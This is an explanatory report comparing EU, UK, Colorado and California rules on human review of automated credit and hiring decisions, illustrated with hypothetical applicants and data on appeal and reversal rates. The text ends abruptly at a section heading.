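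A credit score can be wrong even when the report it is based on is accurate. Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over a coding error that sent lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022 (Law360, *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*). It denies wrongdoing (KIRO 7, *Equifax agrees to proposed $100 million settlement over credit score errors*, 2026). A borrower could have checked every line of her report and found nothing to dispute. The proposed settlement came four years after the error, and people have until late December 2026 to file a claim (Hurley, *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*, 2026).

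A wrong prediction is even harder to contest when the facts and the calculation behind it are right. Ruth did miss payments during her hospital stay, so the bureau may keep them in her file even if she has paid on time since. A statement about her illness probably wouldn't change her score, because scoring models generally don't use such statements. Someone at the bank with the authority to depart from the score would have to read it, and US law doesn't generally require the bank to provide such a person.

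## The right to human review in Europe and the United Kingdom

If Ruth lived in the EU, she might be able to make the bank have a person read her statement and reconsider its decision. Article 22 of the GDPR creates this right for some decisions, and a newer directive requires member states to create a broader one for consumer loans. Which right she could use depends on how much of the decision the bank left to software.

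### The decisions that Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A rejected applicant can usually show a significant effect. Refusing Ruth a loan doesn't change her legal position, but recital 71 lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of serious enough decisions. Smaller setbacks may not qualify. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, distinguishes being passed over in a single transaction, which is not significant enough, from being flagged, downranked or penalised in a way that affects future opportunities. On this view, a driver has no claim for missing one fare but might have one if the platform moves them down the queue for every fare.

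Article 22 can apply even to simple software. In 2019 Finland's data protection ombudsman found that it applied to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which automatically excluded credit applicants using an age limit. The ombudsman objected that age alone does not show whether someone is solvent or willing to pay.

Most disputes are about whether a decision was "solely" automated. A loan officer who can approve applicants below the cut-off, and sometimes does, is making the decision with the help of a score, but if the officer confirms whatever the system proposes, the decision is probably still solely automated.

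### Three exceptions and three safeguards

A company may leave a significant decision to software in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

How broadly necessity is interpreted matters a good deal to job applicants. In their guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones, because people could not practically do it. Owen's employer received 400, which a recruiter could skim in a few days, so it would struggle to show that it had no alternative.

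A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. Ruth could take her hospital records to a reviewer who could change the decision, and the bank would normally have a month to respond. But Article 22 sets no standard for the review, so the reviewer could read everything and refuse her again without saying what would have been enough.

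The safeguards also apply only to decisions that software made alone, which leaves an odd gap. If a recruiter had read Owen's CV carefully and still overlooked his forklift licence, Owen would have no right to a second look under Article 22, because it entitles him only to have a human consider his case.

### A ban or a right to object

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. Under a ban, a bank must qualify for one of the exceptions before it lets software decide, even if nobody complains. Under the other reading, the bank can automate its refusals until somebody objects.

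As Mike recounts, most scholars who wrote on the question, including Brkan, Mendoza and Bygrave, read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban, and so did the data protection authorities. Tosoni, and separately Thouvenin and colleagues, argued that it is a right people have to invoke. The text gives this reading some support, since Article 22 is worded as a right and appears in the chapter on individual rights. The practical objection is that people would have to find out about an automated decision before they could invoke the right, which is hardest for those who know least. Owen, for example, would never invoke it because he thinks a recruiter read his CV.

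The CJEU settled the question in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that Article 22 is a ban in principle and that a company can breach it even if the person concerned never invokes it. The company must therefore show that an exception applies, and a regulator can act without a complaint from someone like Owen.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

The judgment concerned a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after obtaining her credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not tell her how it had weighted her data. It added that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court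 asked the CJEU whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

If the answer had been no, OQ might have had no one to turn to. SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, while the lender could have said that one of its employees made the decision and that it could not explain a score another company had calculated. Splitting the work between two companies would have kept the whole process outside Article 22.

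The CJEU closed this loophole by ruling that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low.

SCHUFA therefore needs an exception of its own. It relied on a German statute on scoring, but the CJEU seriously doubted that the statute was compatible with the GDPR and left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU's answer dealt only with whether the score was a decision, so Mike goes too far in writing that the judgment also rejected SCHUFA's argument about trade secrets. The CJEU addressed trade secrets 14 months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

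The ruling is of limited use to a borrower because it gives her rights against the bureau, which can't grant a loan. She also has to show that the lender drew strongly on the score, which depends on the lender's internal practice. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. A borrower may have to disprove this, although a bank can draw strongly on a score, as the CJEU's test requires, and still consider other things. German trial courts have reached different results. In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg awarded a claimant €1,000 in damages because SCHUFA's scoring had breached Article 22. Other courts have dismissed similar claims when the claimant could not identify a company that had relied heavily on the score.

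Courts have applied the reasoning outside lending too. Within weeks of the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court used it in a case about an algorithm that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work, to help the public employment service decide how much support to offer them. Counsellors had the final say, but the court held that the estimate could still be an automated decision if it largely determined what they did. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine whether that was so.

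Owen's argument would be more direct than OQ's, because the employer ran the ranking for its own purposes and cannot shift responsibility to a second company. A human chose among the 40 shortlisted applicants, but the ranking was the only assessment of the other 360.

### Token reviewers, and the Uber and Ola rulings

*SCHUFA* left open how much a human has to do before a decision stops being solely automated. The most useful answers come from national regulators and courts.

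In 2021 a Portuguese university wanted to use software that monitored students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that Article 22 did not apply because professors would decide whether to investigate. The Portuguese data protection authority disagreed because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores, and without it they might routinely confirm them.

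The Spanish authority reached the opposite result that year for Caixabank, because the bank's employees used their own judgment when they made credit and pricing decisions from customer profiles. The authority still fined the bank €6 million for failing to inform customers properly about the profiles and for relying on invalid consent. In 2022 it also cleared the dating app Grindr, whose staff looked at automated signals before they blocked accounts. Mike thinks the Grindr decision should be reconsidered after *SCHUFA*. Moderators on a platform that handles millions of items a day may not have time to disagree with the software.

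The best-known rulings on token review came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Four drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud, and Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, explains that this defence failed for three of the four because nobody had heard the drivers' side and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information or authority to change the outcome. The burden of proof mattered because the drivers could not see what happened inside Uber's fraud team.

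In a related case, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Other drivers had made similar requests to Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The court ordered both companies to hand over specified data and to explain certain automated decisions.

In October 2023, six months after the ruling for the drivers, the Amsterdam district court found that Uber still had not given two of the deactivated drivers a proper explanation. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties.

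Legal scholars have tried to draw a general test from such cases. Sarra, whom Mike cites with approval, would treat a decision as solely automated unless the company can show that a human intervened in that particular case in a way that would have altered the outcome. General monitoring of the system would not be enough. Taken literally, this test is too strict, because it would count a decision as solely automated even if a reviewer studied the file and agreed with the software. It is better to consider, as the Amsterdam court did, whether the reviewer knew enough to disagree, had the power to do so, and listened to the person affected. A company can pass that test and still employ reviewers who rarely catch errors, which is a separate problem.

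### New rules for loans and platform work

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive avoids the argument over "solely". A borrower has a right to human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee made the final decision. Ruth could:

- get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
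- give the bank her own point of view
- ask the bank to review both the assessment and its decision on the loan

If the bank refused her, it would also have to tell her that it had used automated processing, that she had a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The American letter, by contrast, contains reasons for the refusal but no invitation to contest it. The directive still doesn't define what would oblige the bank to reverse its decision.

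The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so the right is about two weeks old and there is no evidence yet of how lenders respond. If Ruth's country were late in passing its law, she generally couldn't enforce the directive against a private bank. A court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and she might have a claim against the state for her losses, but neither would help her much because she needs a car this month.

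The Platform Work Directive protects people who get their work through platforms such as Uber, whether or not they are employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the same problem arises in those that have not. It goes further than Article 22 for decisions like those the Amsterdam drivers faced, because it requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account.

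For other decisions that an automated system takes or supports, the worker can get an explanation without undue delay from a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss the decision. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation.

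This is the most complete procedure in any of these laws because it includes deadlines and a remedy. It would not help Owen, since he applied for an ordinary warehouse job and a job site that passes on his CV does not organise the work.

### The United Kingdom drops most of the ban

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

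The largest change is to the exceptions. For most decisions, a British company no longer has to show contractual necessity, legal authorisation or explicit consent. It can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data, including its own legitimate interests. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or ethnicity.

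As safeguards, the company must still give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the outcome. If Owen had applied in Manchester, the employer could have let software reject him without proving that it had no alternative. But it would have had to tell him about the decision, and he might then have learned that nobody had read his CV.

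The reform may be a small loss for someone who wants a particular refusal reversed, because she would use the right to a review. It matters more to people who never ask for one. Under the old rule, an employer that automated decisions without good reason broke the law even if no rejected applicant complained. Now an employer that offers the safeguards can reject thousands of people automatically, and only those who ask will have a person review the decision.

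The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has not fully updated its advice to the public. The ICO's *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* opens with a notice that all the data protection provisions of the 2025 Act are in force, but then says that organisations may make such decisions only on the three old grounds. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that an employer needs her consent.

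According to the ICO, people can ask for a review verbally, but a written request lets them set out their evidence and gives them proof that they asked. The organisation has one month to respond, though it can sometimes extend this deadline. The ICO advises anyone unhappy with the result to complain to the organisation first and then to the ICO, or to go to court after taking independent legal advice.

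### The EU proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar but narrower change for the EU, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 to state when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also have let a company rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision.

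Under the current rule, as Turki explains, a human alternative that works equally well can count against a company's claim that it needed to automate the decision. Owen would use this argument about the 400 CVs. Under the proposal, the employer could answer that it needed to choose someone before it could sign a contract, and that it was free to choose by whatever method it liked. Since every hire and every loan requires a decision, the exception could cover nearly all of them.

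Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec tested the proposal on four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the unions. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have had a stronger case against the deactivated drivers, since it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with them. That seems right about the ban. But the proposal kept the safeguards, so Uber would still have owed the drivers human intervention and a chance to give their side, and it had not heard them.

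The study also warned about the Commission's proposal to let companies refuse requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence for an employment dispute. The Uber and Ola drivers had used such requests to find out what the companies' systems were doing. This may be the more important of the study's two warnings, because without these requests a worker might be entitled to a review but have no evidence to give the reviewer.

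The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, at first rejected the change to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, welcomed its deletion from the Council's draft of February 2026. The change returned within two months, after several delegations asked for a compromise, according to the Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new text kept the ban with limited exceptions, but a recital stated that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if the decision could also be made without software.

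The next version, the Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026), kept that recital and all three safeguards. It also narrowed the Commission's change to the rules on data requests. A company could refuse a request as abusive only if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. A worker who honestly wants to know why she lost her account would be much safer under this wording than under the Commission's.

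The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the Council's deal on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the looser necessity test from May survived. Until the two institutions agree on a common text, Owen can still argue that the automated decision wasn't necessary because a recruiter could have read 400 CVs.

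## The Colorado and California rules that begin in January 2027

US federal law gives neither Ruth nor Owen a right to have a person reconsider a refusal. Colorado's new law on automated decisions and California's new privacy regulations go further, and both start to apply on 1 January 2027.

### Which decisions Colorado's law covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and several other essentials. A company has duties under the Act if software "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the software's output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

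Owen's ranking qualifies because it determined which applications the recruiter read. He doesn't have to prove that the decision was fully automated, as he would under Article 22 of the GDPR. Ruth's credit score seems to qualify too.

The Colorado Act gives less protection to people who find work through apps. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, and it excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention software. Both limits would probably exclude the Amsterdam drivers, who lost their Uber accounts after a fraud flag.

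The attorney general, Phil Weiser, must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and they could narrow the definition. In August his department proposed two alternative tests. In certain circumstances, both presume that software materially influenced a decision, but they let the company rebut this. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, companies would find the second test easier to satisfy. The department chose that test in its revised draft of 6 October, as Crenshaw (2026) reports in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce.

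Under that draft, the presumption arises if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this covers a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. But the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed substantial information independently, and only the company has the records needed to show this. The presumption may not cover Owen. If the recruiter never looked at line 57 of the ranking, nobody reviewed the output about him, and he would have to rely on the Act's definition alone.

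A company can also rebut the presumption by pointing to a hard cut-off that it applies consistently. This makes sense for a requirement that people set and software only checks, such as a forklift licence, but much less sense for a bank that refuses everyone with a score below 680, because a model still produces the score. Unless the final rules distinguish the two cases, Ruth's bank could try to avoid the law by giving its loan officers no discretion.

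### What applicants will learn

A company must give notice before it uses the software, but it can do so with a prominent public posting, such as a link beside the application form, which Owen could easily miss.

The more useful notice comes after a refusal. Within 30 days, the company must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it
- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
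- an explanation of the applicant's rights to correction and human review, and how to use them

The Act does not expressly require a company to give reasons for its decision, but the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require it to state its principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a score was one of those reasons, the company would have to disclose the score. If it inferred something about the applicant, it would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. A company that couldn't explain how its software influenced the decision would be breaking the law. The CFPB took much the same position on lenders in circulars it has since withdrawn, and Colorado would extend that position to employers.

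Under the August draft, part of Owen's notice might read:

> We used an automated system to rank 400 applications, and a recruiter read the top 40. The system ranked yours 57th. The principal reason is that it found no forklift licence in your CV.

He would spot the parser's mistake at once.

Ruth's bank could put everything in one letter. Under the August draft, it can use the federal adverse action notice if it adds instructions for getting details of the software and an explanation of her Colorado rights.

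Businesses object to several of these disclosures. Crenshaw wants companies to name only categories of data sources, such as "public records", because tracing every source through a chain of vendors may be impossible. That concern is reasonable for distant suppliers, but an applicant can't correct a record if she doesn't know who holds it. Crenshaw also raises the common objection that people could use scores to copy a model, but a single rank such as 57th reveals very little about the model.

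### Correction and human review

An applicant can ask the company to correct wrong personal data, but not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. Owen could have his licence added to his record, but he couldn't use this right to demand a higher rank.

Under the August draft, an applicant who has corrected her data could ask for reconsideration, and the company would have to repeat the decision process with the right data and send her the result. After an ordinary credit dispute, by contrast, Ruth's bank can ignore her revised report. The bank might still resist a request under the draft, because the correction right builds on Colorado's general privacy law, which exempts many financial institutions. The Act lifts some of that law's exemptions for this purpose, including the one for job applicants, but apparently not the one for banks.

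Applicants can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the software's output
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it

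Article 22 of the GDPR contains no comparable definition. But a Colorado company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The August draft would make the company prove that a review is not commercially reasonable. Relevant factors include the harm to the applicant, whether that harm is reversible, the cost of the review and the company's size. If the refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. Its examples of such a need concern housing, and the draft doesn't specify whether a job counts.

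If one in ten of the 360 applicants whose applications Owen's recruiter never read asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the employer would need 18 hours for the reviews, which seems reasonable. An employer with 40,000 applications and the same rate of requests would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. Companies that reject the most people by software may therefore have the best argument for not reviewing those rejections, although larger companies can afford more reviewers.

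Under one example in the August draft, a lender has to do very little. A shop refuses a customer its credit card, and she requests a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. If Ruth's bank followed this example, nobody would have to read her hospital records. Ruth could answer that the Act itself requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence. The example is hard to reconcile with that requirement, or with the draft's instruction elsewhere to look at new evidence when the software lacked important information.

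The company would have 45 days to complete a review and give reasons that address the applicant's evidence. Since the company can take 30 days to send the first notice, Owen might wait two and a half months for an answer. The draft would suspend the rejection during the review "where possible", but an employer with a vacancy will often argue that it couldn't wait.

Crenshaw considers the revised draft too prescriptive and says the Act requires only a trained reviewer who can override the decision. That description omits the duties to consider evidence and not to default to the automated output, which matter most to an applicant who wants a real review.

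### Enforcement by one office

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If Owen's employer never sends him a notice, he can complain to the attorney general, but the Act gives him no new right to sue.

Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a company notice of a violation and 60 days to cure it before suing. There are exceptions for knowing or repeated violations, and for cases where the attorney general doesn't think a cure is possible. An employer that forgot to notify Owen could presumably cure the violation by sending the notice late, even after someone else had started the job.

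The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act in the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about two days' work a week. The department can also use its existing staff, but it will have to be selective because the Act covers employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

Crenshaw reports that the department plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Because this promise isn't binding, the Chamber wants at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties under them. Weiser leaves office in January, so a successor will decide whether to keep the promise. Technology and banking groups made similar complaints about the timetable at a hearing on 26 October and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer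 Compliance Window*.

Consumer groups, by contrast, worry that the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, called the draft a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies it gave time to fix violations. Those reports should show whether the office uses its powers, though not how many applicants got a decision changed.

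### The lawsuits that remain possible

The Act leaves existing rights to sue intact, including those under Colorado's anti-discrimination law. A company can't defend itself by showing that it sent every notice on time, or that software made the decision.

If an applicant wins a discrimination case over such a decision, the court must divide fault between the deployer and the developer. Suppose Owen proves age discrimination and wins $50,000, and the court finds the employer 60% at fault and the software vendor 40%. The employer would owe $30,000 and the vendor $20,000, unless existing law lets Owen collect the whole sum from one of them. He would want to sue both, and he can find out the vendor's name through the notice. The vendor is liable only if the software materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way the vendor intended, marketed or agreed to.

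The Act also voids indemnity clauses that would shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other party. A vendor can't use its standard contract to make employers pay for the vendor's faults, so it has more reason to test its product. The ban doesn't protect an employer that used the software for something the vendor never intended, if the vendor supplied the documentation the Act requires.

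### The law Colorado repealed, and xAI's lawsuit

The 2026 Act replaces a 2024 Colorado law that never took effect. The legislature dropped the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, among other provisions, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. The 2024 law would also have required employers to conduct annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

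The 2024 law would also have given rejected applicants reasons and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The larger loss is that companies won't have to do the work that law required before they rejected anyone, such as a risk assessment. An assessment might have caught a parser that misses forklift licences. The new law relies much more on applicants like Owen to notice such errors.

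The AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law on 9 April 2026. It argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to make their models' output conform to the state's views. It also raised due process, equal protection and interstate commerce claims (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had tried to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025.

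On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law, which xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly requested. *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Colorado could not penalise violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI was to request the injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026).

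The new law came 17 days after the pause and dropped the duty of care that had required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. xAI could still object to being forced to disclose information, but its main argument no longer clearly applies to anything in the law. As of 20 November, the start date was still 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Davis Polk says the date depends on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the Act contains no such condition.

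### California's narrower test

California's privacy agency wrote its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. They apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and also covers nonprofits.

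The software must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a person counts as involved only if she:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

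Owen's employer would argue that the recruiter made the decision. Owen could reply, as he might in Europe after *SCHUFA*, that she never looked at his application. If a loan officer examines Ruth's file and can approve her despite her score, California's rules would not cover the decision. In Colorado, the bank would still have to give Ruth a notice if the score affected the outcome.

California requires more information before the decision. No later than when it collects the data, a business must explain how the software works, what its output is for, and what happens to people who opt out. After the decision, an applicant can use an access right to learn how the software processed her information, what output it produced, and how the business used that output. Owen could ask for his rank and the parameters behind it. The regulations don't mention a right to correct information, but California's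 privacy law contains a general one.

A business must also let people either opt out of the automated decision and use another process, or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn it. The business chooses which to offer. Opting out would suit Owen if he distrusted the software from the start, but an appeal would be better if he learned only later that it had missed his licence.

Owen may get neither an opt-out nor an appeal, because the rules make an exception for hiring. An employer doesn't have to offer either if it uses the software solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Most employers will describe their ranking software that way. Owen could argue that software that overlooks licences doesn't work, but one missed licence proves little about a system that ranks thousands of people, and he can't see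 the other applicants' results.

California's regulations list lending among the decisions they cover, but the state's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal financial-privacy statute, as well as much of the use of credit reports that the FCRA governs. Ruth's bank would probably rely on both exemptions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt.

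The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state attorney general enforce the regulations. Individuals can sue under the privacy law only over certain data breaches, so Owen couldn't sue under it if his employer ignored an access request or wrongly claimed the hiring exception.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover Owen's rejection? | Yes | Probably, if the employer is large enough, since nobody read his application |
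| What can Owen find out? | The software's role and, under the draft rules, his rank and the principal reasons | How the software processed his data, and its output |
| Can Owen get a human review? | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Not if the hiring exception applies |
| Do the rules cover Ruth's refusal? | Yes, unless the final rules exempt cut-offs like her bank's | Probably not, because of the exemptions for financial data |
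| Can Ruth get a human review? | Yes, if commercially reasonable, but the reviewer may check only that the software worked | Probably not |
| Can either sue for a breach of these rules? | No | No |

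## How many people appeal, and whether reviewers correct errors

A right to human review corrects a wrong refusal only if the applicant uses it and the reviewer notices the mistake. Among people whom a company has wrongly refused, the share who get a correction is:

share who know × share of those who appeal × share of those who win

In a hypothetical example, a lender wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Half of them realise there is a decision they can challenge, 5% of those appeal, and half of the appeals succeed. The lender therefore corrects 125 of the wrongful refusals and leaves 9,875 uncorrected.

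| Invented scenario | Know | Appeal | Win | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 50% | 125 |
| More people appeal | 50% | 20% | 50% | 500 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 50% | 5% | 100% | 250 |

Reviewers who caught every error would only double the number of corrections, because half of the appeals already succeed. The appeal rate has much more room to rise. In practice, the appeal rate and the success rate also affect each other, since people who expect to lose are less likely to appeal.

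### Published appeal rates

Published appeal rates don't fit the formula exactly. They cover appeals against all refusals, including correct ones, because nobody has a list of the people a company wrongly refused.

Figures on how many people appeal and how often reviewers correct errors are scarce for hiring and lending. One source is the Australian public service, where a Merit Protection Commissioner reviews disputed promotions. Government News reports 866 applications for review in 2021–22, 50% more than the year before, partly because of a recruitment round that one agency had outsourced. The contractor used AI-assisted selection with psychometric tests, questionnaires and self-recorded video answers, according to The Mandarin's *Third-party AI throws spanner in works for fair APS recruitment process*. Review committees overturned only 12 of the promotions they reviewed that year, or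 4.46%, but 11 of the 12 came from this round. In 2024–25 the committees overturned 11 of 355, or 3%, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Merit in the APS*. These staff already worked for the government and, unlike Owen, had an outside body to complain to.

US health insurers have to report much more. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims for treatment within their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed, so appeals reversed about one denial in a thousand. Many of the other denials may not have been worth appealing, since a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate claim.

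People appeal more often when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the US public health programme mainly for older people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that these plans fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed, or about 9% of all refusals. The appeal rate is probably higher because the patient is still waiting for treatment and has a doctor who can help.

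Many people don't know all their options for appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of people with health insurance, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, only 34% knew they had this right.

The design of the appeal may affect how often people win. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares the largest insurers in three markets in 2025. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this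 gives insurers a reason to look more carefully the first time. This is plausible, but the markets also differ in their patients and in the treatments that need approval.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. Users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

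One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned more than three quarters of the decisions covered in its first report, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). The centre also complained that platforms make little effort to tell users about their rights. It received more than 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, Courthouse News reports. The platforms had rejected roughly 115 million appeals in two years, so hardly anyone whose appeal is rejected goes on to an outside body.

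### The people who never appeal

People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so an 80% success rate among appeals would not mean that 80% of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong. Some appeals also succeed because the person adds a document that was missing from the original request. In those cases, the first refusal may have been reasonable on the evidence the insurer had.

A random sample avoids this problem. Reviewers for the inspector general examined 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimates that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

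In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of refusals and won just over 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 6 of every 100 refusals. By the estimate above, about 13 of every 100 were wrong. Even if all 6 reversals corrected wrong refusals, about 7 wrong refusals stood. Assuming that insurers were right to reject the other appeals, between 8% and 14% of the people who never appealed had a valid request. This is a rough calculation from a single week, but it suggests that refusals nobody appealed were wrong far less often than the 80% success rate implies, and that appeals missed at least half of the errors.

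In hiring, it is less safe to assume that people who don't appeal have weaker cases. Owen, for example, has a very good case but doesn't know it. A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret, because the original decisions may have been sound or the reviewers may have confirmed whatever the software produced.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

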